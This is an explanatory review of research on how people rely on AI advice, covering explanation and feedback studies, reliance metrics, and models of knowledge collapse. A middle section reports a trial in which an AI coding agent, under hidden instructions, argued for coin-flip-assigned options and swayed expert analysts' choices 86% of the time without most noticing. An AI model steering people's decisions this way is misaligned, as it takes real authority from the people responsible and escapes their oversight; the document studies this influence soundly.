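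Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to decide whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. The researchers chose the cars so that the model's overall advice was right for exactly 75% of them. Participants saw the overall advice alone or with the two separate assessments, and with or without explanations.

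| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate advice | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Overall and separate advice, explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People made more correct decisions the more information they saw, but all four groups would have done better by always following the AI. Explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, a difference that was just statistically significant. They made people more willing to accept advice, but there was no sign that they made people better at spotting errors. People were also more easily persuaded when the photograph and specification assessments agreed, although the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was no more reliable in those cases.

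Simple arithmetic explains how accuracy can rise without better judgement. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, and an explanation makes people accept its advice more often by *d* percentage points, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy then changes by

a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)·d

If the AI is right 75% of the time and explanations make people four percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether or not it is right, people gain three points of accuracy where the AI is right and lose one where it is wrong, so accuracy rises by two points. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change, and if it is right less often, accuracy falls. A person who accepts all the advice is as accurate as the AI, so explanations that work only by persuasion can bring someone up to the AI's level but never beyond it.

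This result does not fully answer Lim and colleagues. Software that highlights words only approximates a model's reasons, and the arguments for the test answers were not the model's reasons at all. Participants in all these experiments could already see the relevant evidence, whereas the doctor in the philosophers' example learned a fact she had missed. The experiments were also too short to show whether explanations preserve skills. Lim and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, though the effect depended on the type of explanation and the field.

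### Learning which explanations to distrust

People usually learn whether to trust an adviser by seeing how the advice turns out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that experiments had made AI help look worse than it is by not letting participants see this. They checked whether the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis had given participants outcome feedback, which means telling them the correct answer after each case or, rarely, after a block of cases. Only ten had. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

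Berger and colleagues then compared the team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, again using Hedges' *g*. According to their statistical model, each interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Studies | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
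| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Human–AI teams that had explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. For teams that had both, the estimate was positive, but the interval includes zero, so complementarity is not established. The evidence that these two groups differ is stronger. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94), and the data were 21 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

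An invented example shows why the combination might matter. A loan officer, who would be right 70% of the time working alone, reviews 30 applications with an AI that is right on 24 of them. The AI's explanations cite either the applicant's payment record or their line of work, and both kinds sound equally sensible. The AI is right in 19 of the 20 cases where it cites the payment record, but in only five of the ten where it cites the line of work.

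Without feedback, she cannot discover that most of the AI's errors come with line-of-work explanations. If she follows the AI throughout, she gets 24 of the 30 cases right. With feedback, by the halfway point she might have seen five of these explanations, two or three of them with wrong answers, and hardly any errors among the other ten cases. If she then relies on her own judgement whenever the AI cites someone's line of work, she will get about 13 of the remaining 15 right, compared with 12 for the AI alone, which brings her total to 25. An experimenter who reported only that average would see a gain of one case, although her accuracy in the second half would gain her two in every 30. There is also about a one in ten chance that her first five line-of-work explanations would include no more than one error, in which case she would probably learn nothing.

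The example works only because one kind of explanation accompanies more errors than the other. If a model's explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, feedback can teach people how often the model is right but not when to doubt it. Berger and colleagues found some support for this in three published datasets that recorded every decision. Participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them only when the task gave them informative signals.

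The re-analysis is limited evidence that feedback makes explanations useful. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so studies with and without it may differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other features coded in the 2024 meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results held, but a feature that nobody coded could still be responsible. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback also comes from only four studies. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which makes complementarity easier to achieve with or without explanations and feedback.

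That experiment is also direct evidence against the idea. Every participant learned the correct answer after each case, and explanations were still no better than a display of the AI's confidence. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after each case and found the same result. Berger and colleagues could reply that 20 to 50 cases are too few, and that averages over a whole session hide what people have learned by the end. Only three of the ten feedback studies examined how people's use of the AI changed over time. An experiment that randomly assigned both feedback and explanations, and ran for hundreds of cases, would be more informative than another re-analysis.

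Real work may also provide less feedback than laboratory experiments. A loan officer waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid.

### Two comparisons with different answers

In their 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over the person working alone. They reported no such association when the comparison was with the better of the person or the AI alone, so their results appear to conflict with those of Berger and colleagues only on the first comparison.

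Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 80%. The person's accuracy rises to 68% with the AI's advice alone and to 74% when the advice comes with an explanation. The explanation has improved the person's accuracy, but the team is still 6 points less accurate than the AI alone. An explanation that only persuades people to accept the advice more often would produce both results whenever the AI is more accurate than the person.

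The −0.31 does not mean that explanations did harm. In the same example, the explanation halved the team's deficit, yet a study that tested only explained advice would still report a loss. The estimate may be so negative because researchers often tested explanations with an AI far better than the participants, as in the fake review study. The two meta-analyses also cover different kinds of explanation. Many of the older systems highlighted parts of the evidence a person already had, while a language model can add facts the person did not know, as in the doctor's case. The person could learn from those facts, but the pooled figures do not separate learning from persuasion.

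If a firm's staff must make the decisions anyway, what matters may be how much better they decide with the AI than without it. A firm that could let the AI decide needs to know whether explanations help staff catch the AI's errors.

### How researchers measure reliance

Final accuracy cannot show whether someone used advice well, because they may have reached the right answer through good judgement, by copying the advice or by already knowing it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure reliance more precisely. Nearly half counted over-reliance and under-reliance from the final decision alone. Another ten used a 2023 method that accounts for what the person thought before seeing the advice.

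| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Judged by the final answer | Judged by the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect reliance on the AI |
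| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The last row is the main reason for the newer method, because when both parties were right from the start, the person's agreement doesn't show how she handles advice. The newer method uses two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to correct advice after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps a right first answer when the advice is wrong. An explanation that merely persuades raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance, while one that helps people judge the advice can raise both.

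The method requires people to answer before they see the advice. Bansal and Mishra and their colleagues showed the advice from the start, so their figures for accepted advice include cases that participants would have got right without it. Raees and Papangelis also point out that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, often on tasks unrelated to anything they knew.

### Could participants have known better?

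In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object, more basically, that researchers can say people decided badly only if they gave them enough information to decide well. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast shows a high chance of rain has chosen sensibly even if the day stays dry. A fair test therefore compares people's decisions with those of an ideal reasoner who has the same information, rather than with the outcome.

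In one hypothetical experiment, people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. They see the flight's details, a model's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and a figure described as the model's confidence. They know that the model is right 80% of the time. One group also gets explanations and follows more of the wrong predictions, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence figure took account of which outcome the model had predicted, so even an ideal reasoner could not have worked out which flights to book.

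Hullman and colleagues checked 46 published studies of decisions made with AI help, and their standard applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to find the best answer, and three of those did so only in some conditions. Another 25 did not, and four reported too little to tell. Many studies also paid participants by one rule and judged their decisions by another.

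The objection applies more to the word "over-reliance" than to the experimental results. Someone who follows advice that is right 80% of the time, and knows nothing more about the case, has decided well even when the advice turns out to be wrong. That decision would still be a failure in a simple count of accepted errors. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups remain valid, so Mishra's participants did accept more advice because they saw explanations, but this does not show that they were careless.

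Hullman and colleagues suggest remedies such as stating the probability that a particular prediction is correct, or showing people past cases with their outcomes. Lim's doctor could use the same kind of information, especially how often the AI is right when it disagrees with her about a patient like this one. Where outcomes eventually become known, a hospital could work that out from its own records, even if nobody can explain the model.

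## When do people let AI make their judgement calls?

A hospital's records cannot show whether a judgement call was right, because they never contain a correct answer to compare it with. Researchers can still measure an AI's influence on such decisions by changing which option it favours and seeing whether people's choices change too.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested how often experts let an AI agent's preference settle a decision that is nominally their own. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

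### Five decisions about a farm advisory service

The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused an outcome. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial by IT之家, describes the task. Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative that subsidised an optional advisory service for its members. The board would extend the service to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise stop it. Participants analysed the cooperative's data with Claude Code and submitted an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

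Farms had chosen whether to join, so the ones that did may already have been better run, and analysts can allow for this in several ways. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions the researchers studied and the two defensible options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | Whether a farm that spends less on the same crop counts as improving |
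| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare how farms changed over time ("difference-in-differences") | How to allow for farms that were already different |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms that enrolled | Whether the estimate describes everyone or those who wanted the service |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally | Whether large farms count for more |
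| Recommendation | Extend the service | Stop it | What the board hears |

One of these choices, how to weight the farms, can change the result. Suppose small farms gained 6% from the service and large farms gained 1%. If 80% of the farms are small but they grow only 30% of the crop, the average gain is 5% when every farm counts equally and 2.5% when farms are weighted by production. Both calculations are correct, but only the first figure is above the board's threshold.

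For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, called the agent's lean. Hidden instructions told the agent to make a strong but honest case for that option, without inventing evidence or hiding information, as Heil (2026) recounts in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. One analyst might have heard good reasons to count every farm equally, while another with the same data heard good reasons to weight farms by production. Neither knew that the agent had been assigned a lean.

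### How often the coin decided

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. In other words, they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The 72% and 86% figures describe the same result, assuming that nobody chose an option just to defy the agent. In 72% of the decisions, the analyst would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and half of those choices matched the agent's lean by chance, so 86% matched in total.

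Participants who had taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, IT之家 reports. With only 50 people, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts, but it does not support the idea that expertise alone protects people from the agent's influence.

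The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but this could be chance (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also seemed to make them 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support, but this was even less certain (p = 0.110).

However, the leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This is probably because those decisions shaped the estimate, which the board's threshold then turned into a recommendation. An analyst who would have resisted a direct push towards extending the service could still have accepted a measure and a weighting that led to recommending it. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

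These results also affect how to read Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, in which an AI classifier credited people with about 70% of planning decisions. A transcript in which the user types "weight each farm equally" shows the user making a decision, even if the agent had just recommended equal weighting. Only an experiment that varies the recommendation can show whether the user's preference or the agent's determined the choice.

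### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The analysts' answers do not show that they were unaware of the agent's influence. People asked to justify a choice normally give reasons for it, and a reason is no worse because an agent suggested it. The analysts were asked whether the recommendation was their own, and the agent had the least direct influence on the recommendation, so some of those who said it was theirs may have been partly right.

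People also failed to notice such influence long before AI agents existed. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students properties with manipulated listing prices. The prices swayed the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted being influenced, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

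The analysts seldom mentioned in their answers that an AI had recommended the choices, whatever they privately knew. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A firm that monitors its use of AI through such self-reports will probably underestimate it.

### Is deferral a mistake when there is no right answer?

Both options were defensible, so none of the agent's advice was wrong and the usual measures of reliance do not apply. An analyst who thought two methods were about equally good lost nothing by taking the one the agent favoured, and saved time. Nicolai Foss, whose essay on the trial Heil summarises, adds that an AI may point people towards better assumptions or catch errors they would have missed.

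Deferral can also be the rational choice. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the legal scholar Thomas Smith accepts that there are strong reasons to follow a machine whose advice is reliably better than a person's own judgement. He worries about the effect of deferring over a career, especially in institutions that demand a justification only from people who depart from the recommendation. Urging people to be braver does not help, because each decision to defer may be sound.

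But the agent's advice in the trial was no better than the alternative, and indifference does not explain everything, since many analysts abandoned a position they had already taken. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is usually a virtue, but Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were convinced or just went along. Either way, most of them would have made the opposite choice if the coin had assigned them the opposite argument.

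An adviser's opinion is normally evidence, because the adviser has weighed both sides before forming it. In the trial, a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so its opinion carried no information about which was better. Participants could not have known this, so it would be unfair to call them careless. An ordinary agent's leanings come from its training rather than from chance. They may reflect what most published analyses do, which is worth knowing, or a habit that nobody chose. The trial shows that an agent's leanings can strongly influence people, but not whether an ordinary agent's leanings deserve to be followed.

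Deferring to AI can do harm even when both options are defensible, because some of these choices are someone else's to make. Whether to count farms equally or by production is partly a question of whose gains matter, and the members of a cooperative might want to settle it themselves. If the analyst doesn't report that the other weighting would reverse the recommendation, the board can't know there was a choice to make. Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain why each choice fits his research question and how the alternatives would change his conclusions before he puts his name on an analysis.

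Foss describes the problem using Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over it. A manager may formally approve an investment when whoever gathered and analysed the information in practice made the decision. The analysts in the trial had formal authority over all five decisions. Raisch and Krakowski wanted people to stay in charge of such decisions because only people can take responsibility for them, but a person can sign a report and answer for it without exercising much real authority.

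### One system's leans in many analyses

Herdagdelen and colleagues worry most about scale. They write that if experts defer to AI systems without noticing, the systems' leanings will settle consequential decisions in science and policy, including in research meant to keep AI safe. Human advisers also have habits, but each adviser's habits affect fewer decisions because different analysts have different advisers.

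Independent analysts differ a great deal. *Same Data, Divergent Results*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 published papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Only 34% of the reanalyses produced an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. About 74% reached the same conclusion as the original researchers, nearly a quarter were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. This spread is useful because it shows how much a finding depends on the analyst's choices.

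An AI agent's choices vary much less. In simulations for the trial, an agent with no assigned leans made four analytical decisions with two options each. It chose the same one of the 16 possible combinations in 91% of 123 runs, according to Heil.

The trial's figures give a rough idea of how this could affect a group of analysts. Suppose two analysts work separately with agents that lean the same way, and each follows the agent on 86% of decisions. They agree when both follow the agent or neither does, which happens on 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of decisions. If the decisions are independent, they agree on all four 33% of the time, compared with 6% if they tossed coins. Real analysts share some views even without AI, so the true difference would be smaller.

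Someone who sees the two reports could easily take their agreement as confirmation. Agarwal and colleagues found this correlation neglect in radiologists, but here the shared evidence is an AI's preference. In Foss's example, three departments recommend the same investment after consulting the same AI system, so the firm's three human approvals may not be independent evaluations.

But some of the variety among unaided analysts is error, and losing it is a benefit. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, so the coin flips do not support this comparison, and the analyses without AI may differ in other ways. If the figures are even roughly right, though, a firm has a good reason to give its analysts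 such an agent, and they will then pick up its leanings as well as its competence.

### How much the trial can support

Foss warns against treating 86% as the rate at which experts generally defer to AI. The trial covered 50 people, one task and one main version of the agent. Its roughly 200 analytical decisions were not independent, because each person made four. No farm depended on the outcome, so participants had less reason to argue than they might have had at work.

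The design probably also made the influence larger than usual. Its decisions had a good case on both sides, and people are easier to sway when they have no strong reason to resist. The researchers also told the agent to argue for its option, whereas an ordinary agent might mention a preference in passing or just write the code accordingly. It is unclear which approach has more influence, because an argument may persuade people but also alerts them that there is a choice, while an unannounced default does neither.

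All three researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and they tested the company's own product. The main result is not flattering, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain it. The most useful check would be a study by another team, using a different agent and a real decision.

### When people can see the errors

When answers can be right or wrong, people can at least learn from the AI's mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less people use an AI after seeing it fail, in a study of 577 American adults recruited online.

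Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, such as a chain of boxes joined by arrows. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams with their own instructions, earning $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price and sold them the chance at that price if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, the best bid is the amount a participant expects to earn, so someone who expects to succeed 60% of the time should bid $0.30.

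People who had seen one error bid $0.27 on average, compared with $0.24 for those who had seen three and $0.21 for those who had seen five. These bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, while the tool's record was 90%, 70% and 50%. The tool's record therefore fell by 40 percentage points across the groups, but the implied expectation fell by only 12. The bids may be low partly because participants doubted their own instructions or disliked taking risks.

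The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at something easy seems unpredictable. The average bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may not mind a tool whose strengths differ from their own as long as they can see the pattern. For example, people use calculators even though calculators can't hold a conversation.

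The analysts at Greenfields had nothing of this kind to learn from. The agent's choice of weighting could never turn out to be wrong, so no experience would have lowered their reliance on it. They could see whether its code ran, and working code may have made its other advice seem more trustworthy, although the trial did not test this. Writing correct code for both weightings does not show special insight into which one a cooperative should use.

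When a task has a right answer, experts can also use their knowledge to check the AI's work. In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants who delegated more were more likely to produce an invalid solution, and experts more often left the task unfinished so that they could break it down and scrutinise the agent's work. But The Transmitter reports a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection, though six readers are too few to support a general rule.

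Many jobs mix decisions that can be checked with decisions that need judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a bank estimating its losses on loans. Choosing how to weight the scenarios is a judgement call, but once the bank has approved the scenarios and their weights, anyone can check the result by recalculating it. If an AI agent does both in a single run, the reviewer who confirms the arithmetic may never notice that the agent also chose the weights.

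### Auditors who discounted the AI

Some experts make the opposite mistake and discount evidence because it comes from AI. Auditors often need specialist evidence to check the estimates in a company's accounts, such as the value of assets that rarely trade. In an experiment that Commerford and colleagues published in 2022, auditors received evidence that contradicted management's estimate. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

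The experiment showed that auditors' judgements were inconsistent, because the source of the evidence changed how much weight they gave it. It could not show that any one auditor chose the wrong figure, since a complex estimate has a range of defensible values. Herdagdelen and colleagues used the same logic when they varied the agent's lean, which also influenced professional judgements when it should not have mattered.

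Letting people contribute to the AI's work does not reliably overcome their aversion to it. A 2024 study by Commerford and colleagues examined the effect of letting auditors provide input to the system. Huang and colleagues report that this effect depended on the auditors' locus of control, the extent to which they believe that outside forces, rather than their own actions, determine what happens to them.

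Several differences could explain why the auditors discounted the AI's advice while the analysts accepted it. The auditing studies are older, and people have since become used to much more capable AI. The analysts also worked with an agent that answered questions and did the coding, so accepting its preference was the easiest way to continue, whereas the auditors' AI made it harder to accept the client's number. An auditor who proposes a correction has to defend it to the client, and may find "our system disagrees" harder to defend than a specialist's opinion. No study has compared these explanations directly, but the last one fits Smith's point about institutions. People may be less willing to follow an AI's advice when they have to justify acting on it than when they only have to justify rejecting it.

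## What does AI do to the knowledge an organisation holds?

People usually learn something when they work out how to weight a sample or estimate a bank's loan losses. Some of what they learn reaches colleagues through files, meetings or example, and the organisation uses it in later decisions. When AI takes over some of the work, decisions may improve while the organisation's knowledge grows, shrinks or moves into a model. Economists have proposed theories in which knowledge grows and others in which it collapses, and several recent trials have measured what people can still do after the AI is taken away.

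### Know-how that a firm can copy

Nonaka described a cycle of four conversions through which people's tacit and explicit knowledge build on each other. Chatterji and colleagues add five more for firms in which an AI model also holds tacit knowledge, and call the enlarged cycle the human-machine knowledge spiral. Their example is again NotCo and its recipe system, Giuseppe.

| Conversion | What moves | At NotCo |
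|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Documents and data into a model | Giuseppe learns from ingredient data, chemical measurements and earlier recipes |
| Embedding | People's tacit knowledge into a model | Chefs rate and correct its recipes |
| Extraction | A model's tacit knowledge into explicit form | Giuseppe proposes pineapple and cabbage |
| Assimilation | A model's tacit knowledge into people's | Chefs who work with unusual combinations begin to notice and expect different things |
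| Machine transfer | One model's tacit knowledge into another | NotCo copies Giuseppe for a new product or customer |

Machine transfer matters most for sharing know-how between teams. A skilled person can teach only a few others at a time, and Marcia Blenko at Bain needed four months of conversations to draw on her colleagues' experience. A company can copy a model cheaply and give it to every team, even though nobody has put its know-how into words. The company can also sell use of the model. In 2022 NotCo raised $70 million to build a business that lets other consumer-goods companies use its AI, Giuseppe, and in 2025 it announced a partnership with the chocolate maker Barry Callebaut. Because models are easy to copy, know-how is also easier to lose, since a leak could give outsiders what a whole team had taught the model.

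A copied model still needs people who can judge its proposals. By 2021 more than twenty chefs and food scientists were testing over 100 of Giuseppe's recipes a month, with several people examining the same prototype. Chatterji and colleagues argue that this apparent duplication creates a shared context for people and the model, which gives proposals meaning. They conclude that access to a powerful model does not by itself add to what an organisation knows.

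The evidence for the five conversions is uneven. The customer-support study supports embedding, because the assistant spread skilled colleagues' practices to newcomers. It also gives some support to assimilation, since staff kept part of their gains when the software failed. Chatterji and colleagues report no results from the Barry Callebaut partnership, so it is not yet known whether what Giuseppe learned from milk substitutes helps with chocolate. The optimistic conclusion depends on assimilation, because without it know-how would accumulate in the model while people's own knowledge did not grow.

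### A system for knowledge that nobody writes down

Some developers want to move tacit knowledge between people without training a model on it. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes a system that does this through the memory of AI assistants. Many assistants now record what their users decided, why, and what failed, with no extra effort from the user.

In Sundaresan's example, Alice is struggling to connect two systems that need to verify users' identities. Her assistant sends a query to the memory of Bob's assistant, which holds the reasoning Bob recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier. Alice gets the answer with Bob's name attached, without anyone interrupting him. Alice and Bob must already have agreed to connect, and Bob can mark topics as private or withdraw access. If that memory holds nothing useful, it can refer the query to one of Bob's colleagues. A central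 server passes queries along without storing what anyone knows.

Sundaresan chose this design because he suspects that staff share less when their employer can see every contribution. The research he cites is mixed. In a study of military officers, close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing, but another study found more sharing where employers monitored staff to develop them. The design also has drawbacks. A colleague's knowledge is unavailable when their computer is offline, new users have nobody to ask, and regulated firms may need audit records that the system is designed not to keep.

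Sundaresan claims to capture only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the traces people leave when they explain a problem to an AI assistant. These would not include a perfumer's skill at judging scents, or anything a person never worked through with AI.

There is no evidence yet that Hivemind helps anyone. Sundaresan ran nine tests with three invented users on one computer, and all nine passed. In one, a search by Alice's assistant found Bob's notes about an engineering system that her team called "compound-registry" and his called "drug-discovery". The tests show that the software works as intended, but no employee has used it, and Sundaresan leaves measuring any benefit to later research. Uchihira's system for gathering skilled workers' voice messages and photographs is at a similar stage. The best evidence that software can pass on tacit knowledge therefore still comes from the customer-support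 assistant.

### Why people might stop adding to the stock

Copying and capturing know-how both depend on people continuing to produce it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which better AI gives people less reason to do so.

Suppose an engineer spends a day tracing and fixing a rare fault in her company's payment system. Acemoglu and colleagues call her understanding of that particular system context-specific knowledge, and her understanding of how such faults arise general knowledge. The general knowledge can help anyone who meets a similar fault later, but her reward comes almost entirely from the repair. If an AI agent supplies the repair, she has little reason to spend the day on it, and her colleagues miss out on what she would have learned.

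In the model, each person must get both the general facts and the facts of their own case right. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge, just as a doctor who has recorded every symptom can't treat a disease she doesn't understand. More general knowledge therefore makes effort more worthwhile, but accurate AI advice about the case makes it less worthwhile, because a person who already has a good answer gains little from improving it slightly.

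The stock of general knowledge also goes out of date. Let *X* be its precision (as before, 1 divided by the error variance), *L* the precision that this period's learning adds, and *D* the uncertainty that changes in the world add each period. The next period's stock, *X′*, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + L) + D

Suppose a community's knowledge, X, is 1 and D, which sets how fast knowledge goes out of date, is 0.25. If the community learns nothing, X falls to 0.8 in one period. Its learning, L, must be about 0.33 to keep X at 1. AI helps people make better decisions now, but it reduces L by reducing their effort, so they pass on less knowledge to those who follow. Acemoglu and colleagues find that people's long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then falls.

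### How far effort has to fall

The stock of general knowledge may shrink or disappear, depending on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people cut their effort when the return on it drops. A 10% fall in the return cuts effort by 10% if the elasticity is 1, and by about 34% if it is 4, because 0.9 to the power of 4 is 0.66. In the model, general knowledge can fall into a self-reinforcing collapse only if the elasticity is above 4.

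The threshold of 4 comes from what happens when little general knowledge is left. The equation implies that the effort needed to maintain a very small stock is proportional to the square of the stock, so halving the stock cuts the effort needed to a quarter. The return on effort is proportional to the square root of the stock, so halving the stock cuts the return by about 29%. With an elasticity of 4, people respond by cutting their effort to exactly a quarter, which matches the effort needed. With 2, they cut it only to a half, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, so knowledge recovers. With 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps falling.

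A field with an elasticity above 4 has a tipping point even without AI, and if its stock of knowledge falls below that point, the knowledge is eventually lost. More accurate AI raises the tipping point until, at some level of accuracy, no starting stock is large enough to last. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the long-run stock, but some knowledge remains at any given level of accuracy.

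Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could first suspend such AI advice while people rebuild general knowledge, and then cap its accuracy permanently. The cap would be hard to set, because their formulas imply that in very large communities at risk of collapse, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. A regulator who slightly misjudged the threshold could therefore cause the collapse. By contrast, in the model, wider pooling of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

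The result also depends on people getting no reward for the general knowledge they produce. That reasonably describes a public forum, but an employer can make writing up repairs part of the job. A firm may therefore be able to prevent a decline that a whole profession could not.

### An appraisal of the model

Nobody has measured the elasticity in any field. This is Kallel and El Louadi's central objection, in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), to the model and to the popular claim that it proves AI will destroy human knowledge. They expect the elasticity to vary widely, because licences, liability and reputation keep physicians, lawyers and engineers learning, whereas people whose effort nobody monitors may cut it sharply. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, says that AI would erode knowledge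 but not eliminate it in professions with mandatory training.

Kallel and El Louadi propose to estimate the response by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting their contributions to shared repositories. But they define the elasticity as the response of effort to the accuracy of AI, while the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to its own return, so their estimate would not be directly comparable with the threshold.

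They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself, and cite AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this in an extension of their model, where AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. The stock then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. Kallel and El Louadi let AI's contribution grow as it becomes more accurate, and then the stock can rise. Which version fits depends on the field. A computer can check a formal proof, so AI can safely add to knowledge in mathematics. Explanations of why a client left or a project failed are much harder to check, and much of what an organisation knows is of this kind.

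Kallel and El Louadi describe one piece of direct evidence that people share less. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. The drop fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis. An employer could recover reasoning from its own chat records, as Hivemind tries to do, but not if nobody had done the reasoning in the first place.

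The most distinctive test of Acemoglu and colleagues' theory would be whether AI's advice deteriorates as human knowledge declines, but that prediction comes from their simplified version of the model. In the original equations, the AI's accuracy is fixed, and its advice stays accurate but becomes useless to people who no longer have the general knowledge to apply it. An AI that kept improving would therefore not refute their theory.

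Kallel and El Louadi raise the further objection that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would make people forgetful, and that similar predictions have repeatedly failed. The two accept that AI agents may be different, because agents can replace the step of reaching a conclusion, while writing only stored the results. Another objection is that the model counts the general knowledge people lose but not the new skills that working with AI may create.

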